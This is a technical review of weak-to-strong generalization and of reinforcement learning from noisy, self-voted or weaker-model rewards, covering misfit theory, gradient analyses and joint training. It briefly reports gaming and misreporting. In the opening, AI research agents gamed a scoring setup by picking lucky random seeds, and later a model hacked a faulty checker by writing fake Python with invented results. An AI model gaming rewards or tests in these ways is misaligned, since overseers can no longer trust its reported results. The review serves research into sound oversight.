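The highest scores on this measure come from a search by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, using labels from the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Qwen3-4B-Base had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

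The methods they found mostly use what the strong model already knows to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction in the strong model's hidden states that separates better responses from worse ones, without using any labels. It gives training examples a high weight where this direction agrees with the teacher and almost none where they disagree. After a first round of training, it adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two responses swap places. Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each teacher label is to be wrong and uses the strong model's own judgment where the teacher seems unreliable. A third, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model represents them.

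These methods worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the runner-up relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code. They also used the method that had scored 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

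Another problem with using 0.97 as a forecast is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time got back a PGR, which takes gold labels to compute. Some gamed the setup, for example by picking lucky random seeds. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but even honest agents used the gold-label feedback to choose among methods. A developer who uses an agreement reward because there are no gold labels can't do that, and has to hope that a method found on other data will transfer.

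### Why disagreeing with a teacher can be a good sign

Burns and colleagues found that students which disagreed more with their teachers' errors did better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They call the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels the misfit, and their inequality is

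student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that fits the teacher perfectly has a misfit of zero, so it doesn't improve on the teacher.

The proof requires that the functions the student could learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set, and that the set includes the true function. The first assumption holds if a developer trains only a network's last, linear layer.

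The argument treats the functions the student could learn as a convex region, with the truth as a point inside it and the teacher as a point outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. At that point, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher while staying inside the region, because the region is convex. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth, which is the inequality.

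So the student improves because it can't reproduce some parts of the teacher's function, and those parts are pure error when the student can represent the truth. This describes a language model poorly when all its parameters are being trained, because it can probably reproduce nearly any answer its references give. Its misfit then depends on when training stops.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only get close to the truth. It adds an error term proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. If that distance is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could cancel most of the 0.12 in the example.

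The inequality doesn't hold when answers are counted as right or wrong. On a question with two possible answers, every disagreement is either a teacher's error that the student fixed or a new error by the student. The gain in accuracy therefore equals the disagreement rate minus twice the rate of new errors. A student that disagrees with its teacher on 12% of questions gains 12 points if it makes no new errors, gains 4 points if new errors make up 4% of all questions, and loses 12 points if every disagreement is a new error. The disagreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer still needs some gold labels.

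Later work weakened the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions. This covers classification, but the student must minimize the KL divergence from its own predictions to the teacher's labels, the reverse of the direction used in normal training. Instead of assuming convexity, they trained a blend of k output layers, which adds an error that shrinks to zero as k grows. In their experiments, about 100 layers were enough for the gain to match the misfit closely.

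*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions by averaging over the randomness in how the two models train. Its inequality has the same form, plus an explicit error term. The term vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. A student close to this average has averaged out the quirks of any one teacher, but it keeps any mistake that all such teachers make. Xu and colleagues also find that more confident student predictions favor weak-to-strong generalization, which fits what the confidence loss did in practice.

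### How a student gets ahead, and how far

Misfit theory measures the gain but doesn't explain where a student gets better information than its teacher has. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found three sources of this information in simple models.

The simplest is noise. They fitted both models by ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights to limit how much it fits random noise. If the teacher's penalty is too small, its labels contain noise that a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, no choice of penalty lets the student outperform the teacher.

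A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better, shrinking the irrelevant weights more than the others. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could have this effect.

In the case closest to a language model, the target has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the teacher and already has the hard part from pretraining. Something like this could happen with an agreement reward if the policy learns from the references the format or conventions of a task it can otherwise solve.

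A student without useful pretraining has much less room to improve on its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The student is stronger only because it is wider. The paper proves that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the student's is at least 0.0675. A similar limit applies to a chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before.

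*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a student can reach this squared rate if it stops at the right time, assuming that a standard approximation holds for their network. Stopping matters because the student learns simple patterns much faster than complex ones. With d inputs, each extra degree of complexity takes roughly d times longer. If the target is simple and the teacher's mistakes are complex, the student goes through a long period in which it has learned the target but few of the mistakes. If training continues forever, the student ends up with the teacher's error.

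When the target mixes patterns of different complexity, each pattern needs a different stopping time, so no single stopping time gives the full improvement. If the teacher is too small to represent the target at all, the student can't recover the target from the teacher's labels.

Medvedev and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to students that start from good pretraining, so it doesn't cap a capable policy. Training for too long is still a risk for pretrained models, as the falling accuracy curves of Burns and colleagues showed.

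### Where it fails

The positive results so far mostly come from training and testing on similar questions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others, using six datasets about helpfulness or harmlessness. The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

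A student's gain over its teacher on the training dataset was a poor guide to its gain on other datasets. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that data but by only 0.5 on another dataset, RAIL. Some students did not beat their teachers even on the dataset they trained on. After ordinary training on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness judgments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 3.1 points less accurate than its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher on questions from the same dataset. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with the confidence loss finished 2.1 points below its teacher on that dataset but 8.1 points above it on another.

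Le and colleagues also report a PGR of 1,537% for one student, because a gain of 1.2 points was divided by a gap of only about 0.08 points between the teacher and the gold-trained strong model. When the gap is that small, the gain in points is a better measure.

Students trained in the ordinary way scored 6.4 points below the strong model's ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the rest remained when students were trained on gold labels. The researchers' method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representations drift from those of the original pretrained model. This cut the part due to weak supervision to 0.23 points, though one student still finished 2.6 points below its teacher on another dataset. Stopping training early also helped a Llama student on all three helpfulness datasets, but less than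 ANCHOR did on each.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that more data wouldn't fix the problem. In their framework, a language model infers which hidden concept a question involves, then answers accordingly. The strong model can answer for every concept but assigns the concepts the wrong probabilities for the new task. The weak model has seen the new task, but its labels contain errors that the strong model can't predict.

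They show that training on the weak labels gives an inconsistent estimate, one that doesn't converge to the truth however much data the strong model gets. Blending two biased sources generally leaves some bias. Refinement, in which the strong model reads weakly labeled examples and then writes better labels, is also inconsistent, because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept. They describe an idealized procedure that would reach the truth, but they don't expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

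This is consistent with the misfit results, because a student can have a smaller error than its teacher and still have an error that never goes away. A policy trained with an agreement reward may therefore improve for a while and then stop, and collecting more questions with the same references won't help.

### Are the references' errors easy to learn?

Burns and colleagues ran initial experiments with artificial teachers that made different kinds of errors. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that strong models gained more from weak labels when the two models' mistakes were less alike.

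Suppose the references are right on 80% of yes/no questions, and their errors are random with respect to the question. For any kind of question, the right answer then earns a reward 80% of the time, so the best general rule is to answer correctly. A policy can copy the errors only by memorizing individual questions. If it learns general rules instead, its accuracy could approach 100%.

In the other set, the references are wrong on all questions like the car wash one, which make up 20% of the set, and right on all the others. The policy can recognize this type of question, and giving the wrong answer to it always earns a reward. Learning a general rule no longer keeps the policy from copying the mistake, because the rule that earns the most reward includes it. The policy's accuracy moves toward 80%.

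Both sets have the same accuracy and the same reference ceiling, so a developer can't use either number to determine which case applies. That depends on whether the references' consensus is wrong more often than right on some recognizable type of question. For questions with many possible answers, it depends on whether one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the references are wrong on 30% of a recognizable type of question, the policy will mostly learn the right answer from them, but at 70% it will mostly learn the wrong one.

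Some subjects make such types more likely. Arithmetic mistakes tend to give different wrong answers, while mistakes from a common misconception or a tempting multiple-choice option tend to give the same one. This fits Liu's results on competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro.

A developer with a few hundred gold labels can look for these types before training by sorting through the questions the references got wrong and checking what they have in common. Rare types are easy to miss. If a type makes up 5% of the questions, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, so the developer would notice if the references got 12 wrong but could miss a mild weakness.

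The policy also has to be able to recognize the type, and it may notice patterns that a person doesn't. A developer can test this by training a simple classifier on the policy's internal representations to predict which questions the references get wrong, then checking it on questions it hasn't seen. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the errors follow a pattern that the policy could learn. Otherwise, the errors may be close to random, or the sample may be too small to show a pattern.

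## What one reinforcement learning step does with a wrong reference answer

Imitation trains a student toward every label it sees, right or wrong, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy samples. If none of the K samples matches a wrong reference answer, the question doesn't change the policy.

Suppose the policy gives the references' answer with probability p. Imitation raises log p, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which is p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so before any normalization, reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the references' answer p times as strongly as imitation does. If p is 2%, the push is a fiftieth as strong, and if p is 20%, it is a fifth as strong.

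### When no sample matches

The chance that none of K samples matches is (1 − p)ᴷ. With eight samples per question:

| Chance per sample of the references' wrong answer | No match | One match | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 8% | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 50% |

If the policy makes the references' mistake 2% of the time, about 85% of groups give no update, so the wrong references mostly have no effect on it. At 20%, about 83% of groups update the policy.

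When exactly one of the eight samples matches the wrong reference answer, its advantage is +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each even if all seven are correct. With two matches, each match gets +1.73 and each of the other samples gets −0.58. The positive advantages in a group of K samples with k matches add up to √(k(K − k)). For K = 8, this sum averages 0.40 per question if the model gives that wrong answer 2% of the time and 2.70 if it does so 20% of the time, so a mistake that is ten times as common gets nearly seven times the total positive advantage.

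The policy that answered "drive" to the car wash question in seven of eight samples would be in the dangerous range. If its true chance of answering "walk" is one in eight, about two thirds of its groups of eight samples will contain at least one "walk", which a mistaken consensus would reward.

Common training choices weaken the protection. With 64 samples per question instead of eight, a 2% mistake appears in 73% of groups. With eight samples and ten passes over the same question, it has an 80% chance of appearing at least once, and each rewarded match makes the next one more likely. The protection is weakest on questions with few possible answers. On a yes/no question, every mistake the policy makes matches a wrong reference answer.

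The same mechanism limits learning from correct references. If the policy gives the reference answer 2% of the time, 85% of groups still contain no matching answer and so provide no learning signal. If the policy stops sampling a correct answer altogether, later rewards cannot directly bring it back. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this danger in self-voting.

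### Wrong labels the policy can and can't produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems after replacing some of the gold labels with wrong ones. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to output, and the active labels were wrong answers it had generated during training. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks.

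| Share of labels replaced | Accuracy with inactive labels | Accuracy with active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the model gained 11 points even though only about 80 problems had a usable label. With 90% active labels, it scored lower than before training. In the middle of the range, the two kinds of label led to math scores less than two points apart, but the gap was wider on three tests of science and general knowledge (57.2% against 49.1% when half the labels were wrong).

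Inactive labels are harmless only if the policy almost never matches them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. The model should seldom match these, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A lone match in their groups of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, and there were no correct labels to offset it. Many of the matching samples were probably guesses, so training would have made guessing more common.

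After finding that 16.4% of a published set of supposedly wrong answers did not belong there, mostly because they were correct, Zhu and Kang also trained the model on its own wrong answers. It finished 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on gold labels. Its average training reward was 149% higher, because it already tended to give those answers. With only 10% of the labels wrong, the model lost 1.5 points on average, and every share of wrong labels they tested did some harm.

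A weaker model's mistakes will be a mixture of these kinds. The policy will rarely repeat an arithmetic slip, but it may well be somewhat prone to a common misconception, because it probably learned from similar text.

### Why a batch can outweigh a wrong answer

If we consider each question alone, a wrong target seems impossible to overcome. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that, in self-voting, extra samples can't help a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. If a policy answers a two-option question correctly 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 73% of the time with nine samples and 98% of the time with 99. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a right answer with four votes loses to a wrong one with seven and gets no reward.

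When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on unlabeled questions, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, although on this view self-voting should never correct a wrong majority.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains this by looking at the whole batch. A GRPO step adds up the gradients from many questions and makes one change to shared parameters. The study found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it, and the other questions accounted for nearly all the rest.

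Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, with 256 questions per step and 16 samples per question. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The self-voting update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those questions, at least for a small enough step size.

The effect also extended to questions outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong before training, 13 (20%) had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, compared with 7% from resampling alone.

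### Shrinkage and misdirection

The study compares two updates computed from the same samples, one with gold rewards and one with majority-vote rewards. It splits the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + E

The coefficient β measures shrinkage, the share of the gold update missing from the vote's update. E is the misdirection, and R is its length divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the policy in a direction the gold labels wouldn't. At step 20 of the main experiment, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, so the vote's update contained 98% of the gold update and pointed about 14 degrees away from it.

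Whether misdirection matters in a large batch depends on how the errors add up. Suppose B questions each contribute a vector of length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √B. If they all point the same way, it has a length of B. Gold gradients share a direction to some extent, because many math questions reward the same good habits. If the errors don't, the gold signal outgrows them as the batch gets larger. The exact relationship is

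R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong target, s_e is the typical length of one question's misdirection, and s_g is the typical length of its gold gradient. The average alignment between two questions' misdirections is ρ_e, and the average alignment between their gold gradients is ρ_g. An alignment of 0 means no shared direction.

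The table shows R when 30% of targets are wrong, the errors have the same length as the gold gradients, and ρ_g = 0.02. The study measured a ρ_g close to this where the majority was right.

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The researchers call errors coherent if they share a direction and incoherent if they don't. As the batch grows, misdirection from incoherent errors shrinks toward zero, while misdirection from coherent errors levels off at ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.30 in this example.

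They found that self-voting errors on math were incoherent. At the start of training, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on the others. Between gradients from self-voting errors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a completely random reward.

### Random errors and errors with a common cause

If each reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. With 20% flips, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The difference in expected reward falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 0.6 times as large. At 50%, the difference and the expected update are both zero.

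In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show that the gap is generally 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. They note that this is exact only when the optimizer subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, whereas GRPO normally does both.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by comparing the direction of each reward's update with the gold direction. Two gold updates from different questions don't match perfectly, so the researchers corrected for sampling noise to estimate the cosine with unlimited questions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and a negative value means the update points away from gold. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

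| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Gold, flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Gold, flipped by a shared rule | 10% | 0.77 |
| Gold, flipped by a shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Gold, flipped by a shared rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote of the policy's samples | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A separately trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
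| Response length | not applicable | −0.42 |

The shared rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so it favored short answers on every question. Flipping 20% of the rewards this way made the update nearly perpendicular to the update from unflipped rewards, while random flips at the same rate did not change its direction.

The reward model's errors were the most closely aligned of any in the comparison, at 0.054, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction. How far an update departs from that direction also depends on the size of the errors and on whether their shared direction conflicts with the gold one.

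Full training runs also show that errors with a common cause can do more harm than frequent random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), two models learned to add and subtract decimals using a correct checker with specific faults added. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts mostly delayed training. When the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy collapsed, because the model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented result.

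Another of their checkers accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Restricting it to errors in one direction halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided checker pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Reference answers whose numerical errors are all too high, or all too low, could have a similar effect.

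### When smaller updates still cost accuracy

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards can lead to a strictly worse final policy, so training for longer may not make up for updates scaled down by 1 − 2ε. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement over whether it does to the penalty for drifting from the original model, which some experiments use and others leave out.

The penalty matters because it doesn't shrink with the reward. Suppose a policy starts 50% right and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(gap / 0.5), where the gap is the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers. With gold rewards the gap is 1, and the policy ends up 88% right. If 20% of the rewards are flipped at random, the gap is 0.6 and the policy ends up 77% right. Longer training doesn't help, because 77% is now the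 optimum. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* used no such penalty.

Models also vary in how well they handle random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

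If a policy memorizes its training questions, the rest of the batch no longer protects it from a wrong label, because each label then mostly affects its own question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested training with up to 90% of the labels corrupted. A Llama model's performance on math tests got worse once half the labels were wrong, but its training reward looked about the same at every level of corruption. Rahman, Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was fitting the wrong labels.

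A model trained with a noisy reward can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for gold rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and the gains mostly didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models. A developer testing an agreement reward on a Qwen model should therefore include a run with random rewards.

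### Where self-voting fell behind gold labels

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the self-voting update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the gold-reward update at the start and at step 20. Even so, after 20 steps the majority answer of 64 samples was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems with self-voting and 84.5% with gold rewards, up from 74.7% before training. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose 23.7 points with self-voting and 26.2 with gold rewards. Self-voting mostly made the policy give its existing majority answer more often.

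The gap may come from errors that build up over many steps. Misdirection within a single step probably isn't the cause, because doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap. Over the nine steps the researchers compared, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated vectors would, but far more slowly than the gold signal.

The comparison of updates also left out questions on which all 16 samples got the same gold reward, which were 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch. Gold labels give no training signal on these questions, but if every sample is wrong, a majority vote still rewards a repeated wrong answer. Including these questions hardly changed the corrected cosine but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75 in the first batch.

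The test most relevant to outside references used a frozen model. At step 20, the researchers replaced the current policy's majority answers with those of the original model from before any training. The original model was almost as accurate, with a correct majority answer on 33% of questions against 35%. But its labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current policy's labels, and R was 0.29 instead of 0.24. The update from the original model's labels was therefore about 25 degrees away from the gold update, compared with 14 degrees for the current policy's labels.

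### What carries over to weaker references

These gradient measurements come from self-voting. The math for how errors add up applies to any reward, including one from weaker references. But the finding that the errors are incoherent is empirical and may not hold when the targets come from other models.

One reason is that a strong policy is often right when its references are wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that at the start of one self-voting run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most of the policy's answers were wrong and rightly got 0. In the 1,000-question example, the references are right on 60% of questions and the agreement reward is right on only 69%. Of the 310 wrong rewards, 250 are zeros for correct answers. Some of those zeros have no effect, because a group of samples with no match produces no update. When at least one sample in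 the group matches the reference, the update makes the correct answers that got 0 less likely.

That 69% is low compared with other work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which model judges that were at most 81% accurate lowered a policy's accuracy, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds aren't universal, since Yang, Bian and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter reference that started at 42.1%. The comparison suggests that developers should measure how often the rewards are right, as well as how often the references are.

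Weaker references may also be wrong on a whole type of question, like the car wash question. The errors on these questions all reward the same habit, so they push the model in the same direction, and a larger batch contains more of them.

The overall cosine can be close to 1 while this happens. If this type makes up 5% of the questions, its errors are ten times as aligned as the gold gradients, and the errors and gold gradients are equally long, R levels off at 0.05 × √10 = 0.16. Without shrinkage, the cosine with the gold update is then 0.99. A developer could conclude from this that the reward is nearly as good as gold labels, even though the policy learns the wrong answer to every question of that type.

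Fixed references repeat these errors at every step. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws a similar distinction for code between random reward errors and those a test suite repeats on the same tasks. Over 100 steps, errors of equal size add up to about ten times the length of one error if their directions are unrelated, but 100 times if they share a direction. The frozen-model test is a warning because fixed references, like the frozen model, don't change with the policy. However, the frozen model was an earlier version of the policy, so its errors may be more or less harmful than those of an unrelated weaker model.

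None of these studies measured how well the update from weaker references matches the gold update for a stronger policy. A developer could measure this before training with the method from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by sampling the policy several times on each of a set of gold-labeled questions and computing both updates from the same samples. For each model, the study used 151 to 636 questions on which the samples included both right and wrong answers. A policy that is already right on most questions will have fewer of these, so it would need a larger labeled set. The developer should also compare the updates separately for each type of question that the references often get wrong, since the average can hide a mismatch on a rare type.

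## Choosing between fixed references and references that train too

A developer can leave the references as they are or train them alongside the policy. A fixed reference can answer every question once before training starts, and its ceiling stays where the developer measured it. But it repeats the same mistakes at every step, and in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* a frozen copy of the policy gave worse guidance than the current one. A reference that trains too may improve and raise the ceiling. But this requires a second training run and access to the reference's weights, and the reference can pick up the policy's mistakes.

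Very few experiments use a weaker model to reward a stronger one. Most of them are by Yang, Bian and colleagues, who tried both fixed references and references that train too, with the same policy.

### Training two models on each other's votes

In their method, two models with no shared parameters each answer the same unlabeled question 12 times, and each model's majority answer becomes the other's target. The program computes both targets before updating either model. With three or more models, the researchers arrange them in a ring, and each model gets its target from one neighbor instead of a pooled vote.

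The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in coding and one in science).

| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | Share of the gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.4% | 0 |
| Self-voting | 54.9% | 0.60 |
| Majority answer of a fixed Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8% | 0.72 |
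| Joint training with Qwen2.5-3B | 57.4% | 0.93 |
| Joint training with Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 1.04 |
| Gold labels | 57.9% | 1 |

The last column is (accuracy − 50.4) / (57.9 − 50.4), the improvement from each reward as a fraction of the improvement from gold labels. The usual measure, performance gap recovered, would subtract the 3B model's accuracy of 42.1% instead of the 7B policy's starting accuracy of 50.4%. By that measure, the 7B model would score 0.53 before any training, and the run with the fixed 3B model would score 0.87 instead of 0.72.

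Yang, Bian and colleagues don't explicitly say that they froze the 3B model in the third row. But they call it a teacher and contrast that run with joint training, which they describe as having no fixed teacher, so they probably did.

During joint training, the 3B model improved from 42.1% to 47.8%, which is still below the 7B model's starting score. The 7B model gained seven points from training with this weaker model. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker reference can improve a stronger policy and that training the reference helps.

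The evidence for the second part is weaker, because it rests on a difference of 1.6 points and the researchers seem to have run each setting once. The evidence for the Llama run's lead over gold labels is weaker still. A variant of that run, in which one of the two models trains on rephrased questions, averaged 58.3%. It beat the gold-trained model only because of GPQA, the small science test, where it scored 31.3% to the gold-trained model's 24.2%. On the other tests, the gold-trained model averaged 63.5% and the variant 62.8%.

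Two methods that use no reference also beat the fixed 3B model, reaching 56.3% and 56.7%. They reward the policy for confident word-by-word predictions, but both became unstable later in training and produced very long responses. The comparison doesn't include a run with random rewards, which alone can improve some Qwen models.

### What the weaker model could teach

Before training, Yang, Bian and colleagues gave pairs of models the same 500 MATH problems and sampled one answer from each. They report how often both models were wrong and how often exactly one was right. They also paired each model with itself, which gives its accuracy. From these figures, one can estimate how often each model in a pair was right when the other was wrong.

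| Weaker partner | Both right | Only Qwen2.5-7B right | Only the partner right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 19% | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 22% | 7% | 29% | 2% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. A policy that learned to copy single answers from the 3B model would lose about 19 points on these problems and gain about 5. The 7B model improved during training, so it must have stopped far short of copying. Even with a majority vote as the target, a policy this far ahead would probably have more to lose than to gain.

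The Llama model was slightly less accurate than the 3B model on these problems (about 50% against 52%), but it was right on more of the questions that the 7B model missed and shared fewer of the 7B model's wrong answers. That may be why it was the better partner. Across twelve runs with four models, partners that agreed less at the end of training gained more over self-voting (a correlation of 0.88).

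### Other stronger models with weaker partners

The same paper contains five more runs in which the partner started out weaker, although the researchers don't present them that way. Four used models that read images, with results averaged over four benchmarks. In the fifth, Phi-4-mini trained in a ring with two weaker models.

| Stronger model and training set | Weaker partner, untrained | Untrained | Self-voting | Joint training | Gold labels |
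|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, open-r1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 51.9% | 71.4% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 51.9% | 71.4% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, open-r1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 39.7% | 43.5% | 47.5% | 47.9% | 48.1% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, MMR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 39.7% | 43.5% | 47.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | Qwen2.5-3B, 42.1%, or Llama-3.2-3B, 38.7% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 51.4% |

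InternVL3.5-8B improved even though its partner started almost 20 points behind, so joint training can work despite a large gap. But in the four image runs, the stronger model finished within half a point of its score from self-voting. The weaker models finished 1.0 to 6.5 points above their own self-voting runs. If a developer only cares about the stronger model, these runs give little reason to train a second one alongside it.

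The text runs are more favorable. Phi-4-mini beat self-voting by 1.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B beat it by 2.5 or 3.3, depending on its partner. Phi-4-mini's lead over gold labels again disappears when GPQA is excluded.

To check whether the extra computing explained the result, Yang, Bian and colleagues also trained both models of a pair separately with self-voting. They scored the majority of eight answers on three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.0% after joint training with Llama-3.1-8B and 71.0% after self-voting. Pooling four answers from each of the jointly trained models gave 72.3%, slightly below Qwen2.5-7B's score without its weaker partner's answers.

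### When joint training ends with the right answer

The paper also has a theorem about when two models that reward each other both learn the right answer. It considers one question and lets p be the chance that a sample from a model is right. Under GRPO, the policy's chance changes at a rate of

speed × (2V − 1)

where V is the probability that the partner's majority answer is right. The speed depends only on the policy's own chance and is always positive, so the partner decides the direction. If the partner's majority is right more than half the time, the policy improves.

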